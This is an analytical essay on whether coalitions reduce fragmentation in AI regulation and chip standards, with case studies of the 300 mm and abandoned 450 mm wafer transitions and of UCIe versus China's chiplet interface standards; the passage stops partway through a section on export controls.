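# Do multi-stakeholder coalitions reduce fragmentation in AI and chip standards?

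## Standards, rulebooks and what a coalition can change

A standard is a documented specification, test method or management procedure that many parties agree to follow. Governments, companies and technical bodies have formed coalitions to write standards for artificial intelligence (AI) and semiconductors together or to align existing ones. Meanwhile, legislatures and rival groups have kept issuing their own requirements. It is unclear whether the coalitions have reduced the number of conflicting requirements firms face or only added more requirements.

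The answer matters to any firm that sells in more than one market. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sets out the duties that a developer of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, has in California, New York and the EU for models it runs only inside the company. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws with nearly the same text, require a published framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which a company can sign to show compliance with the EU AI Act, requires descriptions of how the company has used the model and of all its security measures. It is debatable whether the EU rules cover purely internal use. Deadlines also differ. SB 53 gives a developer 15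 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, while the Code sets between 2 and 15 days depending on severity.

The developer can write three reports, but Delaney and colleagues propose a single one that would satisfy all three authorities. This is feasible because the texts differ mostly in detail. However, no regulator has to accept their template. A developer that also sells in South Korea is subject to another law, which sets requirements for "high-impact" systems in critical sectors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes this law among several new regimes.

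Much of the worry about diverging rules concerns smaller firms, since frontier developers can afford lawyers. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of technical protocols alongside AI laws, treats the divergence as a non-tariff barrier, which imposes no customs duty but makes it hard for small firms to enter a market while large incumbents absorb the cost. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) adds uncertainty about liability and pressure to store data locally. Fritz and Giardini warn that firms may also stay out of a market if they decide it is not worth the paperwork, though this warning does not show how many have done so.

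### Five kinds of requirement

The official definition of a standard is narrower than the everyday one. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". A protocol that one company publishes and its competitors then adopt does not meet this definition, although it serves the same purpose. ANSI's *Technical Barriers to Trade* (2022) explains that under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, standards are voluntary and technical regulations are mandatory.

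The distinction between voluntary standards and laws matters less to a firm, because a customer can require a standard as firmly as a regulator requires compliance with a law. A more useful unit is therefore the rulebook, meaning any set of requirements that a firm must meet in a market or coalition, including standards, laws and conditions of access. The nearest official term is "normative document", which covers standards, technical specifications, codes of practice and regulations in *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from Croatia's standards institute, HZN.

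Five kinds of requirement turn up in these rulebooks:

- An interface specification fixes how two parts connect. The Model Context Protocol does this for AI agents, setting how they invoke outside tools and what data passes between them. In chips, UCIe (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express) does it for chiplets, small pieces of silicon that share one package.
- A test method fixes how to measure something. Singapore's AI Verify is an open-source toolkit for testing AI systems. JEDEC, the chip industry's standards association, publishes procedures in which a laboratory runs chips hot and under voltage for long periods to see how many fail.
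- A management standard covers how an organisation runs itself. ISO/IEC 42001 is the one for AI. Chip makers that supply the car industry follow IATF 16949, a standard for quality management.
- A law binds everyone within its reach: the EU AI Act, for example, or the US Export Administration Regulations, which require a licence to ship certain advanced processors abroad.
- A condition of access decides who may buy or take part at all. Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. In chips the question arises with Pax Silica, a US-led group of states concerned with the supply chain, if members come to favour one another's suppliers.

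These kinds need different remedies. Engineers can connect two incompatible interfaces with an adaptor, which isn't possible with two statutes. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an April 2026 meeting of the Forum for Cooperation on AI, where a participant, whom it doesn't name, made much the same point. On this view, interoperability belongs to the technical layers, where systems exchange information, while the realistic aim for laws and organisations is compatibility, meaning that distinct rules can coexist.

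Fragmentation, then, means that rulebooks for the same matter differ enough to force separate products, tests or paperwork. Ten rulebooks that accept the same test report cause a firm less trouble than two that each require their own. *The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) compares 11 AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions by sorting their text into 74 regulatory requirements. It finds divergence on three layers, even among governments that share the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Governments give the principles different weight, choose different requirements to carry out the same principle, and differ on the details even when they choose the same requirement. SB 53 and the EU Code likewise both require incident reports but set different deadlines. Some of this variety may be harmless or even useful, since different rules can produce similar outcomes,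 which *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) calls functional equivalence.

### Who makes the rules

A multi-stakeholder coalition is a standing group in which at least two of governments, companies, technical bodies and civil society help make common rules. An intergovernmental coalition has governments as its members, even if companies attend or advise, so an attendance list doesn't reliably show which type a coalition is.

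Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, followed several forums from agenda to final text and found that states were in charge at each stage. At the OECD, experts from industry, trade unions, academia and elsewhere drafted an input document for the 2019 AI Recommendation, and intergovernmental bodies then reworked and adopted it. More than 2,000 delegates took part in the first summit on military AI in The Hague, but the Dutch government had negotiated the closing commitment before they arrived. At the request of the United States, states excluded observers from the most sensitive stage of negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention. By this test, several of the best-known forums are mainly intergovernmental: the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, the OECD's work on AI, and the AI summits that began at Bletchley in 2023.

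Companies in a coalition can redesign a connector, but they cannot waive a statute. Governments can recognise each other's certificates, but they may prefer to keep their discretion. The G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers gave companies common language but no common obligations, because it left each jurisdiction to apply the code in its own way.

Proposals from 2026 range from a new international institution to a standards body created by AI companies. In September, the leaders of more than 30 countries, mostly European, signed a call from Finland and Norway for common standards and mandatory testing of frontier AI, and for exploring a new international institution. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the testing but doubts the institution. He prefers the internet's model, in which the Internet Engineering Task Force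 writes technical standards, other bodies handle other functions, and no single authority oversees them all. In June, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked for a US-led coalition on AI rules, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also discussed a standards body of their own. If only companies made its rules, that body would be neither multi-stakeholder nor intergovernmental.

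Middle powers often organise coalitions. A middle power is a state other than the United States or China with real influence over AI or chips, such as Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK or Canada. The EU is also included here. Japan, Italy and Canada put AI on the G7's agenda during their presidencies. South Korea chaired the OECD's drafting, and an official told Natorski that the chairman steered the debate towards a text the United States could accept, so the chair had influence within limits set by the United States.

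### Ten countries and two standards

A small numerical example shows what a coalition can add. Ten countries must each choose standard A or standard B. Five prefer A and five prefer B, perhaps because their own firms helped design the standard they prefer. Each country gets 1 point for every country on its standard, including itself, since a larger network means more suppliers and customers. It gets 4 more points if it uses the standard it prefers.

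Suppose each country starts with its favourite, so each has 5 + 4 = 9 points. If a country that prefers B switches to A alone, it joins a group of six but loses its bonus, so it falls to 6. No country switches, and the split persists. Yet all ten would be better off if everyone used A, because the countries that prefer A would have 14 points and the others 10.

The five B countries can benefit from switching only if they move together. If three switch, each gets 8 points, which is worse than staying. If four switch, they break even at 9, and the fifth, alone on B with 5, gains by following. A coalition can give the countries the assurance they lack that each will switch if the others do.

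If the bonus rises to 6, the split gives each country 11, and a move to A would leave the B countries with 10. They will refuse to move unless someone compensates them. The A countries can afford to, because each would rise from 11 to 16 while each B country would lose only 1. The compensation could be cash, cheap patent licences or the inclusion of parts of B in the common standard.

The arithmetic doesn't favor A over B, since everyone adopting B is the mirror image of everyone adopting A. In *Global Communications and National Power*, Krasner studied this kind of dispute over the radio spectrum and international telecommunications. He concluded that institutions were necessary to solve the coordination problem, and that all parties would have been worse off without them. But many possible agreements would have been better than no agreement, and the relative bargaining power of states decided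 which one they got.

A country could also support both standards, losing 2 points for doing so. With the bonus back at 4, it would score 10 + 4 − 2 = 12, because it connects with all ten countries and keeps its bonus. It can do this without waiting for a coalition. The table compares the outcomes if all five B countries support both standards.

| Outcome | Bonus of 4: countries preferring A | Bonus of 4: countries preferring B | Bonus of 6: countries preferring A | Bonus of 6: countries preferring B |
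|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 9 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Everyone on A only | 14 | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| B countries support both | 14 | 12 | 16 | 14 |

Dual support leaves the B countries better off than a single standard would, and the A countries no worse off. The two sides still disagree over who should pay for it, since each would prefer the other to. An exclusive coalition, one that admits only countries that give up B, rules out dual support. A B country then has to choose between 9 points outside the coalition and at most 10 inside. The A countries gain nothing from the ban in this example and lose 5 points each if the B countries stay out, so a coalition that imposes one must have some other motive, such as security or a wish to weaken a rival.

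The cost of dual support can also decide which standard survives. Goyal and Janssen (1997), in *Non-Exclusive Conventions and Social Coordination*, imagine 100 researchers along a line, the first 10 on one electronic network and the other 90 on a second. Each researcher meets only the two nearest people on either side and can pay extra to join both networks. When two researchers meet, each gets 10 points if both use the first network and 8 if both use the second. In a mixed meeting, the user of the second network gets 7 points and the user of the first gets 4, so the second is safer for someone unsure which network the other person uses.

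If the extra cost is 1, the two researchers at the border join both networks, because each expects 8 points from doing so, against 7.5 on the second network alone and 7 on the first. Nobody else changes, and the two networks coexist indefinitely. If the cost is below 0.5, dual membership spreads along the line, the people behind the border drop the second network because their neighbours can all use the first, and the better network takes over. If the cost is above 2, nobody joins both and the worse network wins. An adaptor that lowers the cost of dual support to a middle level could thus keep two standards in use indefinitely, while one that lowers it far enough would let the better standard win. The result depends on people dealing mostly with neighbours. When everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, one network in the example takes over completely.

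### The convergence scale

Coalitions rarely achieve a single standard, and judging them only as successes or failures would hide most of what they do. A six-step scale measures their progress more precisely.

| Step | What the parties share | What a firm selling in both places still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate rulebooks | Nothing formal | Meets each rulebook from scratch |
| 2. Shared vocabulary | Terms and definitions | Meets each rulebook, but describes its product once |
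| 3. Crosswalk | A table of which requirements in one rulebook correspond to those in another | Reuses evidence where requirements match and fills the gaps |
| 4. Common specification or test | One design or one test procedure | Builds or tests in one way, but may have to repeat the test for each authority |
| 5. Mutual recognition | An agreement that a test or certificate from one jurisdiction counts in another | Tests or certifies once |
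| 6. One rulebook replacing its rivals | The whole rulebook | Follows one set of requirements |

Steps 2 to 5 reduce the conflict between rulebooks but can leave the number of rulebooks unchanged. Coalitions do not always follow the steps in order. For example, two governments can recognise each other's certificates while their requirements still differ. A coalition can also reach step 4 on a connector while its members' laws remain at step 1.

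Most activity on AI is on the lower steps. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw the OECD's principles and its definition of AI as among the closest things to a universal reference point (step 2). They also favoured mapping national frameworks to ISO/IEC 42001, the G7 code and the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST, so that a firm could see how far compliance with one satisfies the rest (step 3). Higher up, *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes competing standards and certification schemes with no mutual recognition agreements, so organisations must pick one or build costly layers to connect them.

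### The counterfactual problem

If all ten countries adopt standard A after years of meetings, the meetings may have had nothing to do with it. Suppose the bonus in the example is only half a point. An even split then gives each country 5.5 points, while a country that switches alone gets 6. The first switch makes the next more attractive, and all ten converge without a coalition. A coalition can make the difference only when the bonus is between 1 and 5 points, because countries then gain by switching together but not by switching alone. An observer who sees the final agreement but doesn't know the size of the bonus cannot tell whether the countries needed a coalition to reach it.

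Economists have met the same difficulty with standard-setting organisations. Patents that these organisations endorse go on being cited for longer than other patents. Rysman and Simcoe, in *Patents and SSO Performance*, consider two explanations, and the organisation deserves credit only under the second. One is a selection effect, in which the organisations pick technologies that were already important or about to become so. The other is a marginal effect, in which endorsement itself leads firms to use a technology that they would otherwise have passed over.

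Selection is at least as likely among governments, because they choose what to sign. More than 60 countries and organisations endorsed the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, while the United States and the UK refused. The signatures show who already found the text acceptable. Rules can also converge without a common forum, because one legislature can copy another's bill. New York's RAISE Act matches California's SB 53 almost throughout. Turobov and colleagues read 327 documents from four bodies (the African Union, the G20 and the Asian and Pacific groups ASEAN and APEC) and found the same ten priority themes in all four. The bodies' memberships overlap, so these are not independent cases, but shared problems could explain much of the agreement.

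Better evidence of a coalition's influence would be a member that, after joining, gave up a rule it preferred, or similar countries outside the coalition that wanted the same result and failed to get it. If members had aligned their rules before the first meeting, the coalition did not cause the alignment. It is just as easy to miss a coalition's influence. If a forum holds ten countries to one standard when they would otherwise have split, the number of rulebooks does not change, and anyone who looks only at that number will conclude that the forum did nothing.

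## The move to 300 mm wafers and the failed move to 450 mm

Chipmakers build many copies of a chip on a round slice of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut them apart. A wider wafer holds more chips, so the industry has moved to a larger size several times. Each move has required new machines throughout the factory. The largest wafers in volume production today are 300 mm across. In the 1990s chipmakers prepared for that size by agreeing on common factory standards before they bought the machines. They later tried the same approach with 450 mm wafers but gave up.

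Single companies had led the earlier moves, Intel to 150 mm wafers and IBM to 200 mm. They bought test wafers, subsidised equipment makers and guaranteed orders. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) reports that people at both companies thought leading had cost more than it was worth. Intel took two years longer than it expected to reach full production in its first 150 mm factory, and a former IBM engineer called the 200 mm move a "fiasco". IBM's effort gave other chipmakers a common wafer size but not common machinery. There were ten systems for carrying 200 mm wafers, and equipment makers placed the loading point at different heights and depths, so a chipmaker had to limit its choice of suppliers or pay for custom interfaces.

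### What had to match

Custom interfaces were a bigger problem at 300 mm. Boxes of the larger wafers were too awkward for staff to carry around all day, so factories needed robots and overhead vehicles. A vehicle can deliver a box to any machine only if every equipment maker has designed for the same box in the same place, and an average factory in 1997 used about 40 types of equipment. Myers (1997), in *The I300I/J300 Joint Guidance Agreement*, describes what chipmakers wanted. He was president of SEMI, the trade body for makers of chip equipment and materials. Four things had to match:

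- Wafers needed the same diameter, edge shape and laser markings.
- Carriers, the boxes that hold the wafers, came down to two types. One was the front-opening unified pod (FOUP), a closed box with a door, and the other was an open cassette. Either could hold 13 or 25 wafers, lying flat and 10 mm apart.
- Load ports, the docks where a machine receives a carrier, had to be on one side of the machine only, with standard couplings to hold the carrier in an exact position.
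- Factory software had to let machines from different companies exchange messages with the factory's computers in the same format.

Equipment makers sold to chipmakers in Japan, the rest of Asia, America and Europe. If Japan had adopted one set of requirements and everyone else another, equipment makers would have had to develop two versions of each machine, and developing just one could cost $25 million or more. Myers, speaking for the suppliers, favoured early standards at 300 mm because they would reduce the number of options his members had to develop and support, although suppliers don't always welcome standards because they like their products to stand out.

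### From two consortia to joint guidance

Two camps did form. In the United States, the new International 300mm Initiative (I300I) was a subsidiary of SEMATECH, a research consortium that American chipmakers and the US government had founded in 1987 to compete with Japan. Japanese chipmakers discussed joining the American effort but set up their own company, Selete. Ham and colleagues suspect that Japanese membership would have been politically impossible anyway, since US taxpayers had put about $850 million into SEMATECH by 1996. Japan also had a liaison group for standards, J300, formed in 1994 according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *300mm Standardization Activities*.

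| Group | Founded | Members | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| J300 | 1994 | Five Japanese industry bodies | Settle what Japan wanted from the standards |
| I300I | November 1995 | 13 chipmakers: AMD, IBM, Intel, Lucent, Motorola and Texas Instruments from the US; Philips, Siemens and STMicroelectronics from Europe; Hyundai, LG and Samsung from South Korea; TSMC from Taiwan | Set common requirements and test machines |
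| Selete | February 1996 | Ten Japanese chipmakers: Fujitsu, Hitachi, Matsushita, Mitsubishi, NEC, Oki, Sanyo, Sharp, Sony and Toshiba | Test machines and help to improve them |

The two consortia included 23 of the world's 25 largest chipmakers. I300I was open only to chipmakers, but the wider arrangement was a multi-stakeholder coalition because J300 and SEMI brought in industry and technical bodies.

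The chipmakers in I300I first reconciled their own requirements. In Semiconductor Digest's *I300I guides 300 mm transition*, an engineer at the carrier maker Asyst recalled that there had once been eight carrier options. I300I and J300 then spent a year comparing their lists of requirements, and in July 1997 they presented the 33-page *Global Joint Guidance for 300-mm Semiconductor Factories* on behalf of 23 chipmakers. Semiconductor Digest's *One book for 300-mm* (1997) reported that they had settled on two carriers instead of four. They had not agreed on factory software or safety, and SEMI still differed with a Japanese industry association over the shape of the wafer's edge and the laser markings. Frank Robertson, who ran I300I, warned that without standardisation "the cost of the transition will be prohibitive".

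The guidance described what customers wanted. SEMI was responsible for turning it into standards, with industry volunteers drafting specifications and voting on them. This gave suppliers a say in the details, although the largest buyers had already set the direction.

I300I closed on 30 June 1999. By then it had run 64 equipment demonstrations and published nearly 1,000 pages of guidelines, according to Bakashi, Youngson and Goodall (1999) in *300 mm Moves into the Next Century*. They expected the number of international standards it had supported to reach nearly 40 by the end of August. I300I also checked each machine against more than 200 items and found that suppliers' compliance began to improve steadily after about six months. Bakashi and colleagues worked for I300I, so they had reason to present its record well, but factories' later use of the 300 mm standards supports their account.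 Toyoshima, in *Tutorial Overview of the SEMI Software Standard GEM300*, says factories have relied on the 300 mm software standards for more than 20 years. PDF Solutions' *Introduction to the SEMI E30* adds that all 300 mm factories require equipment to comply with them.

### Who paid for 300 mm

The chipmakers budgeted little for the consortia compared with what their suppliers expected to spend on the move to 300 mm. I300I began with $26 million for 18 months, about $2 million per member. Selete's members committed more, about $280 million over five years, partly because they paid for the test wafers and did some of the development work themselves. SEMI estimated that the move would cost equipment and materials makers $14 billion, so the two consortia's initial budgets together came to about 2% of that amount.

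In return, Myers expected the larger wafers to cut the cost of making chips by as much as 20 to 30%. This was a forecast, and it covered the whole move to 300 mm, so it doesn't show how much the standards saved. Bakashi and colleagues also credit uniform equipment with lower costs, but they give no figure.

Suppliers then did not get the sales they were counting on. Chipmakers had learned to fit more chips on 200 mm wafers, and an industry downturn in 1997 and the Asian financial crisis left them with spare capacity. In late 1997 they still expected seven pilot lines to open in 1998 and high-volume factories in 2000. By mid-1998 no pilot line was running, and the date for high-volume production had slipped to 2002. Ham and colleagues found that the suppliers who had tried hardest to meet the original schedule were worse off than those who had ignored it.

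Chip History's *300mm Semiconductor Wafers and the revolution that almost wasn't* (1998), by equipment industry analyst G. Dan Hutcheson, describes the quarrel that followed. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, two of the largest equipment makers, held $1.2 billion of 300 mm machines that nobody was buying, while I300I wanted more tests, which cost $1 million to $2 million per machine. Hutcheson expected Applied Materials to leave and take most of the others with it. Some of his readers complained that the standards kept changing, so they had to test designs they couldn't finalise.

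I300I called a summit in July. According to Chip History's *300mm Semiconductor Wafers get a reprieve* (1998), the chipmakers agreed to consider new ways of financing the move and to rethink the tests and the timing, and Applied Materials stayed. Many suppliers also turned to "bridge tools", machines that could handle 200 mm wafers at first and 300 mm wafers later, much like the dual support in the example of ten countries. Production factories did open, but only after about seven years of preparation, as Mautz estimates in *Investigations of 300mm Wafer Tool Set Progress and Performance*.

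### The Global 450 Consortium

By 2007, SEMATECH's manufacturing arm was working on a consensus plan for the next wafer size (Semiconductor Digest, *Developing a consensus-based plan for the next wafer size transition*, 2007). In 2008, Intel, Samsung and TSMC set 2012 as their target for starting the move to 450 mm. In September 2011 they joined IBM and GlobalFoundries in the Global 450 Consortium (G450C), based at a state college of nanotechnology in Albany, New York, but they missed the 2012 target.

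The governor announced investments of $4.4 billion, which are often attributed to the consortium alone, but the press release in Griffiss Business Park's *SUNYIT part of $4.4 billion nanotechnology announcement* (2011) shows that they covered two projects, one of them an IBM-led programme on new generations of chips. New York promised $400 million to the college and nothing to the companies. In *Industry and Government Come Together for Technology Advancement*, Krzanich, then Intel's head of manufacturing, reported that combined commitments to the consortium itself were at least $575 million. Fudzilla's *ASML pulls plug on new generation of computer chips* later put the total at about $825 million over five years, with a little more than half from equipment suppliers. If that is right, suppliers provided most of the funding, although the consortium's company members were all chipmakers.

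A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm one, and chipmakers hoped it would cut costs by 30%. But only companies with enormous output could fill a 450 mm factory, and an Applied Materials vice president told Silicon Semiconductor that there might be only five or six of them. Equipment makers would have had to develop a new set of machines for those few customers, who would then need fewer machines to make the same number of chips. ASML, the leading maker of lithography scanners, could offer its customers no savings from the larger wafer, because a scanner prints one small area at a time and takes longer to cover a larger wafer.

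The Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022) records TSMC's reasons for withdrawing. Chiang, the company's head of research and development at the time, called larger wafers "a game for the big guy to take advantage on the small guy", because equipment makers put their best technology into the new size and small chipmakers can't afford to follow. This had suited TSMC at 300 mm, when it was competing with smaller firms such as UMC. By 2013 its rivals were Intel and Samsung, both larger. Chiang estimated that TSMC had 6,000 research engineers to Intel's 8,000, and that 450 mm would occupy 3,000 at each company, leaving TSMC with 3,000 for everything else and Intel with 5,000.

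Chiang took this argument to TSMC's chief executive, Morris Chang, who agreed after at least ten internal meetings. In July 2013 ASML brought Intel, Samsung and TSMC together in San Francisco. Intel's representative urged all three companies to contribute, Samsung's said nothing, and Chiang replied that TSMC's priority was advanced technology. By Chiang's account, Intel's representative then walked out, and the effort to move to 450 mm wafers ended there.

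The 450 mm effort ended more gradually than that. Two months later, G450C (2013) announced that suppliers were delivering more than 25 machines that year. McLellan (2014) reported in *The State of 450mm Wafers. And Intel Gossip* that G450C's general manager was still planning in January 2014 for volume production in 2018 or 2019. ASML had meanwhile stopped developing 450 mm scanners, and Intel pulled back during 2014. McGrath (2017) reported in *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* that the consortium wound down at the end of 2016, when its members decided against an optional second phase.

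### Coalition or costs?

Each move had a consortium of leading chipmakers, and SEMI wrote standards for both. Having a coalition therefore can't explain why only the 300 mm move succeeded. The suppliers' share of the cost can't explain it alone either, because suppliers paid for most of the 300 mm move too.

The expected return differed much more. At 300 mm, suppliers could hope to sell to more than 20 chipmakers, and they still came close to revolt. At 450 mm, they could expect only a handful of customers, and they remembered the losses of 1998. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chipmakers have stopped beating the 450mm drums* reports that TSMC became less enthusiastic when it found that suppliers would not fund all of their own research, and that Samsung backed away partly for the same reason. TSMC is especially informative because it joined both coalitions. It supported the larger wafer when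 the move would hurt its rivals more, and opposed it when the move would hurt TSMC more. In terms of the ten-country example, TSMC needed compensation, but Intel was asking it to contribute.

Chiang's account may be unreliable, because he gave it nine years after the events, gave himself a central part, and misremembered which companies had led the earlier moves. Van Gerven's *TSMC pulled the plug on 450-mm wafers for fear of Intel* accepts his account and concludes that competition ended the move to 450 mm, rather than cost or the difficulty of developing a new kind of lithography at the same time. That conclusion is probably too strong, because Intel had its own reasons to hesitate, including the underused factories and empty new building that SemiWiki mentions. Weak demand had delayed 300 mm as well, but enough chipmakers wanted that size for the work to resume.

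The coalition had more effect on the kind of factory that resulted. IBM's move to 200 mm went ahead without common standards and left ten carrier systems. For 300 mm, the consortia agreed on two carrier systems before the factories opened. Automation would have pushed chipmakers towards a common carrier anyway, so the consortia don't deserve all the credit. But a single chipmaker could not have told suppliers what companies in Japan, Europe, Korea and the United States would all accept.

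On the convergence scale, the 300 mm work reached step 4, a common specification. An equipment maker could build one load port for all its customers but could not rely on one test. I300I and Selete tested machines differently and had trouble sharing results, and one supplier told Hutcheson that every chipmaker would do its own evaluation regardless. The 450 mm attempt also reached step 4. SEMI's *450mm standards* lists specifications for the wafers and their shipping boxes, but no chipmaker opened a volume factory to use them.

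## Chiplet interfaces: UCIe and the Chinese standards

Common standards let chipmakers combine machines from many suppliers in a 300 mm factory. Some chipmakers now want to combine chiplets, or small dies, from many suppliers in one package. LaPedus, in *Chiplet Consortium Releases New Spec*, calls this a fast and low-cost way to develop complex chips. Many of the largest chip companies back UCIe as the interface for connecting chiplets. Chinese companies also belong to the UCIe consortium, but Chinese organisations have written their own interface specifications.

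Chiplets are appealing partly because they reduce the waste from manufacturing defects. If random defects leave 60% of large dies usable, splitting the same circuit into four equal chiplets leaves about 88% of the chiplets usable (0.88⁴ ≈ 0.6), and the maker throws away only the bad ones. In *Introducing the UCIe 3.0 Specification*, Das Sharma (2025) gives three more reasons to use chiplets: lithography machines can't print a die above a certain size, a company can reuse one chiplet in several products, and it can make each chiplet with the process that suits it best. Das Sharma is an Intel engineer and was the UCIe consortium's chairman.

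### What an interface has to specify

A company that designs all its own chiplets can connect them however it likes. The drawback, as BTW Media explains, is that another supplier can't provide a die without first learning and implementing that company's private link. An interface for several suppliers has to cover four things:

- The physical link includes the position and spacing of the metal contacts, or bumps, and the voltage, speed and timing of the signals. If the bumps on two dies don't match, software can't make up for it.
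- The protocol sets how a chiplet divides data into packets, what the packets mean, and what happens when one arrives with an error.
- The packaging determines how fine the wiring can be. According to UCIe Consortium's *UCIe 2.0 Specification* (2024), bumps in a standard package are 100 to 130 micrometres apart and signals can travel up to 25 mm. Advanced packages join the dies through an extra piece of silicon, with bumps 25 to 55 micrometres apart and a reach of under 2 mm.
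- Testing needs common rules because the finest bumps are too small for a probe, and a chiplet in the middle of a package may have no outside pins. Engineers then have to reach it through its neighbours.

Chiplets from different suppliers have different temperature limits and sensors, so UCIe 3.0 added shared signals for slowing down or shutting off the whole package in response to overheating.

### The UCIe consortium

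Intel developed UCIe from its own earlier interface and donated it to the founding members, according to Intel's *Industry Leaders Foster Open Ecosystem for Chiplet-Based Design*. The ten founders were the chip designers AMD, Arm and Qualcomm; the manufacturers Intel, Samsung and TSMC; the packaging company ASE; and Google Cloud, Meta and Microsoft, which run large data centres. They formed the consortium in March 2022 and incorporated it in June. Two elected members, Nvidia and China's Alibaba, brought the board to 12, according to Trader (2022) in *UCIe Consortium Incorporates, Nvidia and Alibaba Round Out Board*.

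The consortium has since released a new version almost every year. Version 1.0 connected dies side by side, and version 2.0 (August 2024) added vertical stacking and a common system for testing and management. Version 3.0 (August 2025) doubled the top speed. The consortium announced the latest version, 4.0, in November 2026 in a press release on TechPowerUp, *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration*. Version 4.0 adds a standard link to memory chiplets and protection against false reports of a chiplet's condition. The consortium promises that new versions will work with older ones, to protect members' existing investments.

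There are three classes of membership. The fees below come from UCIe Consortium's *Participation Agreement* and date from June 2022.

| Class | First-year fee | What a member gets |
|---|---|---|
| Promoter | $50,000 | A seat on the board |
| Contributor | $20,000 | A place in the technical working groups, access to drafts, and the chance to stand for the board |
| Adopter | $5,000 | Final specifications and patent protections, but no drafts |

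Newcomers can apply to the UCIe Consortium only as contributors or adopters, according to its *Become A Member*. Half of the board comes up for election each year, so a contributor can win a seat.

The participation agreement has no clause on nationality or export controls, though it also binds members to the consortium's bylaws and patent policy. The 2024 list of more than 130 members includes over 20 Chinese firms, among them the memory maker CXMT, the packaging companies JCET and Tongfu, and the phone-chip designer Unisoc. It also includes Futurewei, Huawei's American research company. UCIe Consortium's *UCIe™ (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express™) Consortium Releases its 1.1 Specification* still listed Alibaba among the consortium's leaders in 2023.

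UCIe barely counts as a multi-stakeholder coalition. Its members are almost all companies, plus a few research institutes and universities, and no government has a seat on the board.

### The Chinese specifications

In March 2023 the China Chiplet League, an industry group, published the Advanced Cost-driven Chiplet Interface (ACC 1.0). According to the announcement *China's fully independent and controllable chiplet high speed serial port standard*, the league had existed since September 2020 and a research institute was ACC's lead developer. Design & Reuse noted that the first report of ACC gave no technical details. A draft for cars, ACC_RV 1.0, followed. According to notes on jia.je, it can carry CXL (which connects processors to memory and accelerators), AXI (which Arm designed for connecting blocks inside a chip) or a custom stream. UCIe can carry all of these too.

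The national standard, GB/T 46280, has more official backing. SESEC's *HiPi Forum Unveils Milestone Chiplet Interconnection Standards* describes its December 2025 launch in Beijing, where ministry and city officials spoke. The HiPi Alliance, a chip industry group with close ties to Tsinghua University, led the work under a national standards committee. Its five parts cover general principles, the protocol, the data link, and the physical link for two kinds of package. China published them in August 2025, and they took effect on 1 March 2026. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so companies need not follow it.

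A third document does not fit a simple division into two opposing camps. In February 2026 the China Computer Industry Association published *Artificial intelligence chips – test method of inter-card interface for chiplets* (2026), which covers the link between an AI processor and the communication chiplet that connects it to other processors. Its drafters include the AI chip companies Biren, MetaX and Hygon. The drafters based the tests on UCIe 2.0, which users must have to apply the standard. They took only terminology from GB/T 46280, including the definition of "interconnection".

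The table compares the three designs. The details of GB/T 46280 come from its parts on protocols (SAMR and SAC's *Specification for chiplet interconnection interface*, 2025), the data link (SAMR and SAC, 2025) and the physical link in standard packages (SAMR and SAC, 2025). SAMR is China's market regulator, and SAC is its standards administration.

| | UCIe 2.0 | Association's test standard | GB/T 46280 |
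|---|---|---|---|
| Data connections in one unit of the link | 16 in a standard package, 64 in an advanced one | 16 and 64 | 38 in an example for a standard package |
| Protocols | PCIe, CXL, or a stream such as AXI | AXI and AXI-Stream | AXI, a memory protocol called HAI, or a custom protocol |
| Internal interfaces between layers | RDI and FDI | RDI and FDI | CPIF and PAIF |

The association's standard also matches UCIe on speed, with tests at the same six rates from 4 to 32 billion transfers per second on each connection. At the top rate, a link of 16 connections carries 16 × 32 = 512 billion bits per second in each direction. The standard lacks the newer UCIe 3.0 rates of 48 and 64 billion transfers per second.

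GB/T 46280 broadly resembles UCIe. Both divide the work into layers, send data in small blocks called flits, and check for errors and retransmit. But their physical links appear to differ. GB/T 46280 gives an example link width of 38, which matches neither of UCIe's widths, although one example doesn't prove that every GB/T link has a different width. The word "lane" also means a single data connection in UCIe but a group of them in the English translation of GB/T 46280.

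The two interfaces are easiest to bridge at the protocol level. Since both can carry AXI, a designer could keep most of a chiplet's circuits and change only the link at its edge, but this would still require a second version of the die. To connect two finished dies with different links, a company would need a third die between them that supports both. It could also put both links on every die, but both would take up space along the edge, which is already scarce in AI chips. Supporting both interfaces is therefore more expensive than supporting two software formats.

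### Export controls, packaging, cost and patents

DIGITIMES presented ACC as a response to China's isolation under US technology restrictions. At the launch of GB/T 46280, a speaker from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, called for a self-reliant chiplet ecosystem. Design & Reuse suggested that chiplets could let older Chinese production lines supply parts of fairly advanced chips, although the main processor would need a leading-edge process.

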